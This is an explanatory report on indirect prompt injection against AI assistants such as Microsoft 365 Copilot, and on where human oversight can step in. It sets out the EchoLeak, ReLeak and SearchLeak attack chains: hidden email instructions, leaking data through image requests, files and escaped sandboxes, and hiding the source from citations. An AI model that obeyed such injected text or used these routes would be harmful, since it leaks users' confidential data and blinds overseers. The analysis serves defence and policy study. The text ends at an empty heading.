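# AI assistants that read untrusted content on their own, and what remains of human oversight

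## How can an email that nobody opened give orders to an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are among the best known. Early versions worked mainly with what their users typed. Current ones also read their users' email, files, calendars and chats, search the web, and in many setups send messages or change records. Much of what they read comes from people the user has never met. Untrusted input is any text, image or file an assistant reads that could have been created by someone other than its user or its operator, the company or department that sets the assistant up.

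Untrusted input is a security problem because the language model that writes the assistant's answers and chooses its actions can treat a passage in an email as a request from the user. Many safety claims assume that a person will notice and step in before any harm results. Whether anyone can do that depends partly on how much the assistant reads before a person looks.

### From a question to an answer

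A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text it takes in is called its context, and normally includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the conversation so far. If the answer depends on something in the user's mailbox, other software has to find the relevant messages and add them to the context, a step called retrieval.

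According to Microsoft's technical documentation, when a user enters a prompt, Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to open and adds what it finds to the prompt. The enlarged prompt goes to the model, and the response comes back to the user. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists the sources as work data (such as emails, files, chats and meetings), the web, and anything the user attaches. Of these, only the attachments are sure to be items the user picked.

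Copilot can retrieve an email that nobody has opened because it works from a search index. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that Microsoft's search service indexes the text of a message, including text that a human reader cannot see, and that Copilot can then draw on it. Copilot can also draw on shared mailboxes, which often take mail from the public, if the user has access to them.

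The permission check does not help much here, because it tests whether the user may open an item, and people are entitled to read their own mail, including mail from strangers. Microsoft does have a control that filters by sender instead. According to Microsoft's notice to administrators, *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), it keeps mail from outside the organisation out of Copilot's answers. The control has been in preview since June 2026, its general release has slipped to June 2027, and it is off unless an administrator turns it on. A trial in Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) shows that the inbox and Copilot's context are separate. A message from Google stayed in the inbox, where the user could still read it, but Copilot could no longer find it.

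Assistants also have tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs at the model's request, such as opening a web page, sending an email or adding a row to a table. The model writes the request in a set format, the software carries it out, and the result goes back into the context, where it may also be untrusted input. With tools, a misled model can take bad actions as well as give bad answers. CyberScoop reported a demonstration by OpenAI in which a planted email contained instructions for an agent (an assistant that takes a series of steps on its own) to send a resignation letter to the user's boss.

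### Why the model cannot simply tell the difference

Everything in the context reaches the model as one continuous stream. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which label one passage as the user's words and another as the output of a tool. The tag on tool output is supposed to mean that the model should use the content but never obey it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far models respect these tags. They trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to measure which role a model was assigning to a passage. Wording affected the assigned role more than the tags did, and text that sounded like a user registered as the user's even inside a tag that marked it as outside content.

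Part of the problem begins in the first step of processing, when the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Ordinary models use the same embedding for a word whether it occurs in an instruction or in a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model's design to rotate the embeddings of documents, so that they differ from those of instructions from the start. Models with this change scored better on tests of how well they separate instructions from documents, even without dedicated safety training, but the better scores don't guarantee that a model will always keep them separate.

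Databases had a similar problem, but programmers have largely solved it. Many websites pass what a visitor types to a database, using a command language called SQL. Carelessly written programs used to paste the visitor's text straight into the command, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could get the database to run it. This attack is called SQL injection. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program fixes the command first, leaving an empty slot, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database then treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

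David C argued against treating prompt injection like SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on the website of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database distinguishes instructions from data, so software can prevent SQL injection by keeping them separate. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, with no built-in distinction between the two. Developers try to add one with tags, training and warnings, but because the underlying technology lacks it, he thinks the weakness may never have a complete fix.

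People often want an assistant to act on what an email contains, which creates a further difficulty that better engineering of the model would not remove. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of a message that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The assistant should take this factual claim into account if it is true, and a defence that blocks all influence from outside text would make it ignore a genuine approval. But if the claim is false, it is the attack, and separating instructions from data does not determine whether the claim is true.

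### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an attack in which an assistant follows instructions in content it reads as if its user had given them. It is called "indirect" because the attacker is not the person typing to the assistant. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it has turned data into an instruction without access to the recruiter's system.

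The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people usually pictured users misusing a chatbot they were talking to. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Bing Chat's sidebar could read the web page a user had open, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. They also distinguished between leaving text where a search would find it and sending text to a chosen target, such as a personal assistant or an email program with a built-in language model. Such products were only beginning to appear at the time.

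Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, notes that an attacker needs only a plain text file, and can also use images, audio or video if the model accepts them.

### Forty messages, one from a stranger

Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the week's mail, and it retrieves forty messages. Thirty-nine are from colleagues and clients, and one is an unopened newsletter from a garden-furniture company the manager has never dealt with. At the bottom of the newsletter, in text the same colour as the background, the company has added a line asking AI assistants to mention its spring sale first.

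The manager types a request and sees a summary a few seconds later. In the inbox, the newsletter is one unread line with a sender and a subject. The model receives something like a long document, which contains the operator's instructions, the manager's request and all forty messages with their signatures, quoted replies and footers. This includes the newsletter text that was coloured to hide it from human readers. The model therefore has two passages about what the summary should contain, one from the manager and one from the newsletter.

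The model will probably ignore the company's line most of the time. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected instructions aimed at AI systems from real websites and tested them on 13 models in 5,200 trials of web-page summarising. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was about 1% or less when the page's structure was kept. The result is weak evidence about a message written with one particular assistant in mind, because 54 stock templates accounted for 95% of the collected instructions.

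If the model complies, the summary opens with garden furniture, which briefly puzzles the manager but leaks nothing. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as a data leak or an action the user did not intend. This is reasonable, because any text in the context is there to influence the output. But a line asking for the contents of the other thirty-nine messages would reach the model the same way, and no one would have read it first.

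### Reading without being asked to read

The newsletter is an example of automatic processing, in which the assistant reads an item that its user has neither chosen nor seen. Automatic processing has three common forms, which differ in how removed the user is from what the assistant is doing.

In the example, the software retrieves the email while handling an unrelated request. The user is present and has just asked for something, but the software picks the items. Even if the user doesn't mention email, a question about a project may bring in any message that appears relevant, whoever sent it.

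Assistants can also read messages on a schedule or as they arrive, with no user at the screen. In one sample task from Microsoft's *Updates to Scheduled Prompts in Copilot Chat*, Copilot goes through the user's meetings, email and Teams messages every Friday at four o'clock and prepares follow-ups for review. The user writes that instruction once, and it then applies to messages that have not been written yet. Agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants, can also start work in response to an event instead of relying on user input. Microsoft gives a newly received email as one such event, in which case the sender decides when the agent runs.

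According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, a published agent reacts every time its trigger event occurs. The trigger sends the agent a single message, which can contain both information about the event and the builder's instructions for handling it. To run unattended, the agent must use the builder's credentials for every action that needs a login, so it works with the builder's access rights while the builder may be doing something else.

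In the remaining form, an agent encounters the instructions on a web page it visits during a task. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks for help with holiday research, and the agent comes across harmful instructions in a comment or review on a listing. The user did not choose the page and, even if watching, would often not see the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,300 instructions to AI systems on 11,700 pages, most of them in a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses, and about 70% were in parts of the page's code that a browser never displays.

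The user's request also affects how easily an injection can succeed. The current version of OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises against broad instructions, such as telling an agent to review all of a user's email and do whatever is needed, because they make it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. A narrow request reduces the risk but does not remove it.

### What "zero-click" means

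Security researchers call an attack zero-click when the victim doesn't have to act on the hostile item, for example by opening the email, following a link or downloading a file. When the target is an AI assistant, the victim has usually still done something, although people sometimes take the term to mean otherwise. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a study of a zero-click flaw in Copilot that Microsoft has since repaired, assume that the victim at least occasionally asks Copilot for ordinary things, such as a summary of recent emails. Copilot's normal retrieval then brings in the hostile message. The main exception is an agent that starts work whenever an email arrives, because the victim may then be absent.

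A one-click attack needs the victim to open one link and approve nothing further. Whether an attack needs that click may depend on how the data leaves. Microsoft describes leaks in which the assistant's answer includes an image from an attacker's server. The user's browser requests the image automatically, and the address it requests can contain private data. If the answer includes a link instead, the data leaves only when the user clicks. That click is poor evidence of consent, because the user has decided to open a page and may not know that the address contains their data.

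## Where do oversight designs assume that a person will look?

A human checkpoint is a point at which a person can see what is about to happen and prevent it, so the click in a one-click attack does not count. After a hostile email arrives, a design can involve a person at six points: choosing what the assistant reads, seeing what it has read, approving an action, checking the output, interrupting the work, and reviewing the record afterwards.

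At any of these points, the person needs to know that there is something to decide, and needs enough information, time to think, and the power to refuse. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw a similar list from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. On their definition, people oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power (they can change what happens), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation), self-control (they can decide freely and stay attentive) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk). For example, a stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power, and a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander undermines self-control.

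Fitting intentions may be a harder condition to meet than they seem, because the person who approves an assistant's actions is usually the one who asked for the work and wants it finished. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, suggests that designers can make good intentions more likely by making oversight a motivating and satisfying job. That could help people whose job is oversight, but it is less useful for an office manager who uses an assistant to avoid reading forty messages.

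### From the inbox to the log

To choose what the assistant reads, the office manager would need to see a list of the forty messages with their senders' names, and be able to remove some, before the model received them. In ordinary retrieval, the software chooses. Users who follow OpenAI's advice to give narrow instructions make some of the choice themselves, but only roughly. With Microsoft's control on external mail, an administrator has to choose in advance, without seeing any particular message.

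The manager can see what the model has read only by seeing the same text. Opening the newsletter would not be enough, because its last line is hidden. If the assistant lists its sources beside the answer, the manager at least learns that a stranger's newsletter contributed to it. But the list appears with the answer, after the model has read everything and made any tool calls.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes approval prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse one proposed action, as the most common safeguard. OpenAI's system card for Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in 2025, describes confirmations before actions with real-world consequences and a "watch mode", in which the agent requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Microsoft favors fewer checks, and told the US standards agency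 NIST in a consultation response that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

For approval to work, the software must hold the action until the person answers, show exactly what will go where, and then do only that. Even then, the approval prompt can omit information the person needs. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. A note from a vendor contains injected instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report file. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent may use the email tool, and the file name looks ordinary. The person has notice, time and the power to refuse, but the prompt doesn't show that the agent copied the raw rows into the file several steps earlier.

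Checking the output is the checkpoint people are most likely to use without realizing it. The manager reads the summary, sees garden furniture at the top and discards the summary. This works well for a draft email that waits for someone to press send, but badly for omissions, because the manager would only notice that the summary left out a client's complaint by knowing what was in the messages they hoped not to read. It also comes too late to stop a leak through an image, which has already happened by the time the answer is on the screen.

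To interrupt an agent, a person must be watching, recognise that a step is wrong, and react before the step is complete. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, can stop it partway through a task or "redirect its approach". A person may have many chances to do so during an hour-long programming job, but sending an email takes a single tool call, which can finish before anyone has read it.

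The record comes last. It is not strictly a checkpoint, because the action it describes has already happened, but it can help prevent a repeat and guide repairs where they are possible. Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them as a unit. An undo stack could realistically restore a deleted calendar entry, but it could not take back a document that a stranger has already downloaded. A useful record also needs a reader with the time and authority to act on it, and it should come from software that logs the agent's actual calls, not from the model's account of them.

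### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these checkpoints legal duties. *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

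Article 14 contains no general rule that a system must ask before it acts. It requires confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two people must separately confirm a result before the organisation using the system acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For everything else, Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and leaves it to the provider (the company that develops the system) to identify them.

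The EU AI Act also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, a tendency it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They also find it weak, because a provider has only to make awareness possible and need not reduce the bias. The bias arises among the staff of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, where motivation and working arrangements matter as well as design. A breach would also be hard to prove, since for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have concluded.

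None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the amended Article 113, the requirements start on 2 December 2027 for systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices.

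Most email assistants will fall outside Article 14 even then. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the areas in Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Summarising an office manager's mail is not on the list, although scoring job applicants' CVs would fall under employment.

The boundary may move, however. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system would count as high-risk if its provider presented it as broadly applicable and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted them. Several assistants are sold for almost any office task, so the final wording may matter to their makers.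 The guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding even when final.

### Can a duty to supervise make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in public decisions, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Green argues that most research contradicts their central assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People defer to automated advice, and when they override it, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explaining how an algorithm reached its result can increase trust in wrong results, and automation bias persists even after people are trained.

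Green draws a second, more damaging conclusion from this. A rule requiring human supervision makes a system look safe enough to adopt even when people cannot supervise it, and shifts blame to its users when something goes wrong. Green gives the example of a Detroit man whom police wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who chose the system had far more control over the outcome than the officers who used it. An assistant's approval prompt could shift blame in the same way, since the vendor can point out after a leak that the user pressed "allow".

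Green says that much of the analysis applies outside government, but it deals mainly with predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, where nobody can know the right answer at the time. Deciding to stop an AI assistant from sending a payroll file to an unknown address should be easier, provided that the prompt shows the file and the address.

Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic about the research, calling the results mixed and pointing to cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. Green also cites one such case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues also describe a promising approach in which the machine produces a set of possible answers and a person chooses only when the set contains more than one. This has led to more accurate decisions on certain tasks.

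The clearest loophole Green identifies is in laws that restrict only "solely" automated decisions, because an organisation can escape them by adding a person who rubber-stamps the result. But under the draft guidelines on the AI Act, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises them, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, so a provider could not escape the rules by adding a nominal reviewer. Article 14 also applies in addition to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

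These replies address the loophole better than the false reassurance. A prompt can reassure a buyer or an auditor even if no one has tested whether users refuse the actions they should. Green would require public agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Requiring evidence is reasonable for assistants too, even if Green underrates human reviewers. A vendor that relies on its users to stop attacks should know how often the assistant asks them in time and how often they then refuse.

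### The stop rate

Those two quantities can be combined. Let *q* be the chance that the assistant asks a person before the harm occurs, and let *c* be the chance that the person refuses when asked. The stop rate, *s*, is the chance that both happen:

*s* = *q* × *c*

Because *c* covers only the cases in which the assistant has asked, the multiplication is valid even if the two are related. Requests made after the data has left do not count towards *q*.

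Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study who saw a conventional approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests, which can serve as an illustrative value of *c*. If an assistant asked such people before every harmful action, *s* would be 1 × 0.45, or 45%. If it asked before one harmful action in five, *s* would be 0.2 × 0.45, or 9%. Training that made people twice as likely to refuse would then raise *s* from 9% to 18%.

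If the data leaves through an image in the assistant's answer and no prompt appears, *q* is zero, so *s* = *q* × *c* is zero for any value of *c*. Even a perfectly careful person, with *c* equal to 1, stops none of these leaks. Training, warnings and clearer prompts all act on *c*, so none of them helps until the design gives the person a chance to refuse.

Raising *q* may lower *c*, because an assistant that asks about everything may cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention to approval prompts as they are repeated. Doubling *q* improves the stop rate only if *c* stays above half its former value. If an assistant goes from asking half the time to asking every time, and its users' refusal rate falls from 80% to 30%, the stop rate drops from 40% to 30%.

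The figures also have to apply to the attack in question. A vendor might truthfully report that its assistant asks before 95% of consequential actions, but attackers can look for a route through the other 5%, where *q* is zero. A high *c* also doesn't make someone a good reviewer, because a person who refuses every request scores 100% but gets no work done.

When the stop rate is zero, no approval decision will prevent harm from an attack. The attack may still fail because the model ignores the injected instructions or other software blocks the action. Someone who happens to be watching might also interrupt, but the assistant will not have alerted them.

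### Seven claims

Safety arguments for assistants that read untrusted input draw on seven claims, often several at once.

1. The user chooses what the assistant reads. If so, a stranger's email enters the context only because someone let it in.
2. Nothing consequential happens without approval. In terms of the stop rate, *q* is close to 1, including for actions that don't look like actions, such as loading an image.
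3. A person will catch a bad action when asked. This is a claim about *c*, and it has to hold for the fiftieth prompt of the day as well as the first.
4. An automatic reviewer, meaning a model or classifier that allows or blocks an assistant's actions in place of the user, can stand in for the person. Such a reviewer does not get bored, but it may read the same hostile text as the assistant.
5. Fixed limits hold when nobody is watching. These are restrictions that ordinary software enforces whatever the model decides; Meta's Rule of Two, for instance, is a guideline on which powers an agent should not combine without supervision.
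6. The user can stop the assistant in time, which depends on how long the harmful step takes and on whether anyone is there to see it.
7. The record shows afterwards what happened, in enough detail for someone to tell what the assistant read, what it did and what left.

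## What happened when Microsoft 365 Copilot read hostile emails?

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, built EchoLeak, a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It began with a single email, and the recipient only had to keep using Copilot. EchoLeak is a counterexample to the claims that users choose what an assistant reads and that nothing consequential happens without their approval.

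Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft began repairs in the spring and put the full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft's notice, reproduced in exploitDog's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited.

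Most of the public detail comes from Aim Labs, which found the flaw. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack on behalf of Aim Labs and recommends the company's own product as protection. Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, worked largely from Aim Labs' account. Microsoft accepted the report and fixed the flaw, so its existence isn't in doubt, but the claims about how hard the attack would have been to stop are Aim Labs' own.

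### From the inbox to the attacker's server

An outside attacker emails an employee of an organisation that uses Copilot. Only the organisation's staff can ask Copilot questions, but the mailbox it searches accepts mail from anyone, so keeping outsiders from using Copilot gives no protection against this attack.

When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. In Aim Labs' demonstration, questions on various topics triggered this retrieval. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes an answer that includes an image. The employee's app loads the image automatically, and the image request carries confidential data to a server the attacker controls.

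According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation, the emails and files Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. This was less than everything the employee had permission to open. What Copilot retrieved depended partly on the question, so an employee who asked about a planned merger would have exposed more than one who asked about parking.

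### Where was the employee?

The employee did not choose to let Copilot read the email. Retrieval selected it, and the employee may not have known it existed.

The employee would normally check the sources listed with the answer to see what Copilot had read. The hostile email also got Copilot to omit that email from the list. Ravia counts the list among the safeguards that the attack defeated, and it was the only one meant for the user to see.

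No approval prompt appeared, and it is hard to say which step should have triggered one. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email on its own, so a rule requiring it to ask before sending a message would never have applied. Copilot wrote an answer, as the employee had asked, and the app displayed it. The harmful step was loading an image, which browsers routinely do without asking for approval.

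The employee could check the answer only after the data had leaked. Reddy and Gujral compare what was left on the screen to a broken link or a broken image. A broken image usually means that a web page has a fault, so even a careful reader had no particular reason to report it.

To interrupt Copilot, the user would have had to become suspicious in the few seconds between the question and the answer. Even closing the window might not have stopped the attack, judging by another flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that the security firm Varonis found and that became public in January 2026. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that an attack using that flaw kept running after the user had closed the chat.

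The remaining check is to review the records afterwards. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), an article about a later set of Copilot attacks, lists what a forensic investigator would need to compare: the outside emails received in the period, Copilot's searches of mailboxes and files, any answers containing image addresses, and the browser's requests to outside sites. An organisation that kept all of these could probably reconstruct a leak. But someone would first have to suspect a leak, and EchoLeak gave the employee no sign of one.

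So the employee had no decision to make at any stage, and the stop rate, *q*, was zero. Ravia concludes that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no user behaviour or administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

The researchers developed the attack in stages. Their first version put a link in Copilot's answer, and the employee had to click it. Another version used an image but worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to a stranger's site. The final version required neither a click nor an accepted invitation. Someone who assessed only the first version might reasonably have recommended a warning about links, which would not have stopped the final one. A newly reported flaw may depend on the victim's help only because the researchers have not yet found a way to do without it.

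### The defences that did not need a person

Microsoft relied on three automatic defences, not on the employee, to stop attacks like this, and all three failed. A classifier checked incoming content for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a restriction limited the sites from which the browser could load images.

Only the classifier relied on a model's judgement. The link filter and the image restriction applied fixed rules, which failed because they did not cover every case. Gaps like these are more familiar and easier to fix than a model's misjudgement, but they still let data out.

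Ravia argues that the industry needs a more specific name for what went wrong and proposes "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model). The term describes an attack in which instructions from an untrusted source direct the model to trusted data without the user's explicit consent. The underlying idea is the principle of least privilege, long established in computer security, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. Under this principle, an email from outside the organisation should not be able to direct the model to internal files.

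This is a convincing description of EchoLeak, and it points to something a defence could look for besides suspicious wording. It would be harder to apply as a general rule. If a client emails to ask whether last year's prices still hold, the office manager may well want Copilot to read the email and then check the internal price list. In that case too, an outside email has directed the model to internal data. Telling the two cases apart depends on what the user wanted and where the data goes next.

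Reddy and Gujral recommend, among other measures, separating outside content from internal documents in the model's context. They also mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in certain contexts. They accept that Copilot may then miss relevant information.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, almost eighteen months after the EchoLeak disclosure, Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak*. Faisal (2026) gives the dates and catalogue numbers in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Cato reported the chains to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and the ranges in the last column follow from those two dates.

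| How the data left | Catalogue number | Fixed in 2026 | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's answer | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | 12 to 16 weeks |
| A file that Copilot created | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | 12 to 15 weeks |
| Code that Copilot ran | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | 4 to 7 weeks |

The first half of the attack had hardly changed. An outsider sent an email, and Copilot loaded it into its context when the victim made an ordinary request. The victim did not have to open the email, click anything or, as Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) adds, approve any permissions. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions again failed to block the email. Microsoft again made the fixes on its own servers, and Cato knows of no attacks on real customers.

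The second half had changed because Copilot could now save Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and run short programs. The researchers found a way to get data out through each ability. The programs were supposed to run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no network connection, but the researchers got past that restriction. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a score of 8.6.

In EchoLeak, the data left when the answer appeared, so the victim was still at the screen. In the chain that used files, Copilot saved the data in a file, and the data left the organisation later, when Microsoft's own background software processed that file. The user might have gone home by then. Copilot created files and ran programs in these chains without asking, though a designer could sensibly treat both as actions that require approval.

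By the time of ReLeak, administrators had one new option, Microsoft's preview control on external mail. Wherever it was on, the control should have kept the hostile email out of Copilot's answers. It would also have kept out every client's email, which may explain why few organisations would want it on for everyone.

According to Nexo Causal, Cato's researchers used AI agents to probe Copilot for weaknesses and refine their attacks. Attackers can do the same, so people may find new flaws faster even if Microsoft repairs the old ones well.

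Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in saying so, but the facts partly support it. An unread email could still direct Copilot in the summer of 2026, which was the central problem in EchoLeak. However, the researchers needed new ways to get data out, which suggests that Microsoft's fix for the original one held. Microsoft seems to have been blocking ways to extract data without stopping emails from directing Copilot. This is defensible if nobody knows how to prevent that, but every ability that Copilot gains may give attackers another way to get data out.

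There is less public evidence for ReLeak than for EchoLeak. Much of the coverage traces back to Cato and a single report by the news site BleepingComputer. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) grades the story as credible but not yet confirmed by an independent or official source. Two of the three catalogue entries were still only reserved numbers when Faisal wrote.

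### Is a click on a genuine Microsoft link a human checkpoint?

A Copilot flaw that came between EchoLeak and ReLeak did require the victim to click a link. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the attack, which targeted the search function in the business version of Copilot and which the firm made public on 15 June 2026. The victim received a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, and opening it started a Copilot search that the attacker had worded in advance. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox, calendar and indexed files, and the results were sent out in a request for an image. They could include emails, meeting details, private documents and one-time login codes. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that the victim did not type anything.

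In SearchLeak, the instructions arrived in the link, so Copilot didn't have to read a hostile email. The attacker also had more control over what Copilot retrieved, because the attacker wrote the question, while in EchoLeak retrieval depended partly on what the employee asked.

The victim could have prevented the leak by not clicking, and so had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. But the victim lacked epistemic access, because nothing about the link revealed that opening it would start a search through the company's files. A careful employee who followed the standard advice to check where a suspicious link leads would have been reassured, because this one led to Microsoft. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warns that phishing protection and address filters may also have trouble detecting a link on Microsoft's own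 domain. After the click, the victim had no further chance to object. Varonis, quoted in ThreatCluster's *SearchLeak attack turns Copilot Enterprise into an insider threat*, says the attack required "no plugins, no special permissions, no second click".

Requiring a click reduces the number of victims, because many people ignore links from strangers. But ignoring a link isn't oversight of the assistant, whether the employee does it out of suspicion or boredom. A page that showed the proposed search and asked whether to run it would have been a checkpoint.

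### What the severity scores measure

Official records differ on whether SearchLeak requires user interaction, in this case a click. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, gives it a severity score of 6.5 and lists user interaction as "required". The US National Vulnerability Database reportedly scored it 7.5. The change log in CVEfeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that an analysis of 8 June set user interaction to "none" and gave every other metric the same value as Microsoft did.

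Both scores come from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public formula. For a flaw like this one, it adds a number for the harm done to a number for how easily an attacker can do it, and rounds up to the next tenth. The harm comes to 3.595 in both versions. The ease of attack is a product of four factors, and the one for user interaction is 0.85 if the attack needs no help from a user and 0.62 if it does:

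No interaction: 3.595 + (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85) = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

Interaction required: 3.595 + (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62) = 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5.

SearchLeak needed a click and EchoLeak did not, but that difference accounts for only about one point of the gap between their severity scores of 6.5 and 9.3. Genevois Informatique's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows that EchoLeak also scored higher because its effects reached beyond the vulnerable component and because it allowed some tampering with data. If EchoLeak had needed a click, it would still have scored 8.2.

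Microsoft's score fits the wording of the standard better, because the only test is whether someone other than the attacker has to take part, and SearchLeak required that. The reason for the other score isn't public, and it may not reflect a considered view about clicks. The analysis behind it came a week before Varonis explained the attack, when the public description of the flaw was a single sentence.

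EchoLeak's score of "none" is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the standard, though, because somebody had to ask Copilot a question. The scorers evidently treated everyday use of the product as no interaction. That is sensible, but opening a link to microsoft.com is also everyday use for many office workers. Version 4.0 of the standard has a middle category for users who take part without making a conscious decision, and EchoLeak seems to fit it well. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for EchoLeak, lists the version 4.0 score as pending.

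The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a different test, which includes whether an attacker could automate the attack. CISA answered "yes" for EchoLeak, according to Genevois Informatique, and "no" for SearchLeak, according to Exploit Intel's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Whether the attack can be automated is probably the most useful way to think about the click. An attacker who needs a click has to persuade people, and some will not cooperate. The need for a click affects how quickly an attack can spread through an organisation, but it is little evidence of whether any particular employee had a fair chance to stop it.

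Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own severity scale, although its score of 6.5 counts as medium under the public formula. An administrator who sorts flaws by score alone would have given it low priority. That would have made no difference here, because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when it published the notice.

### How often do such attacks work, and how many flaws are left?

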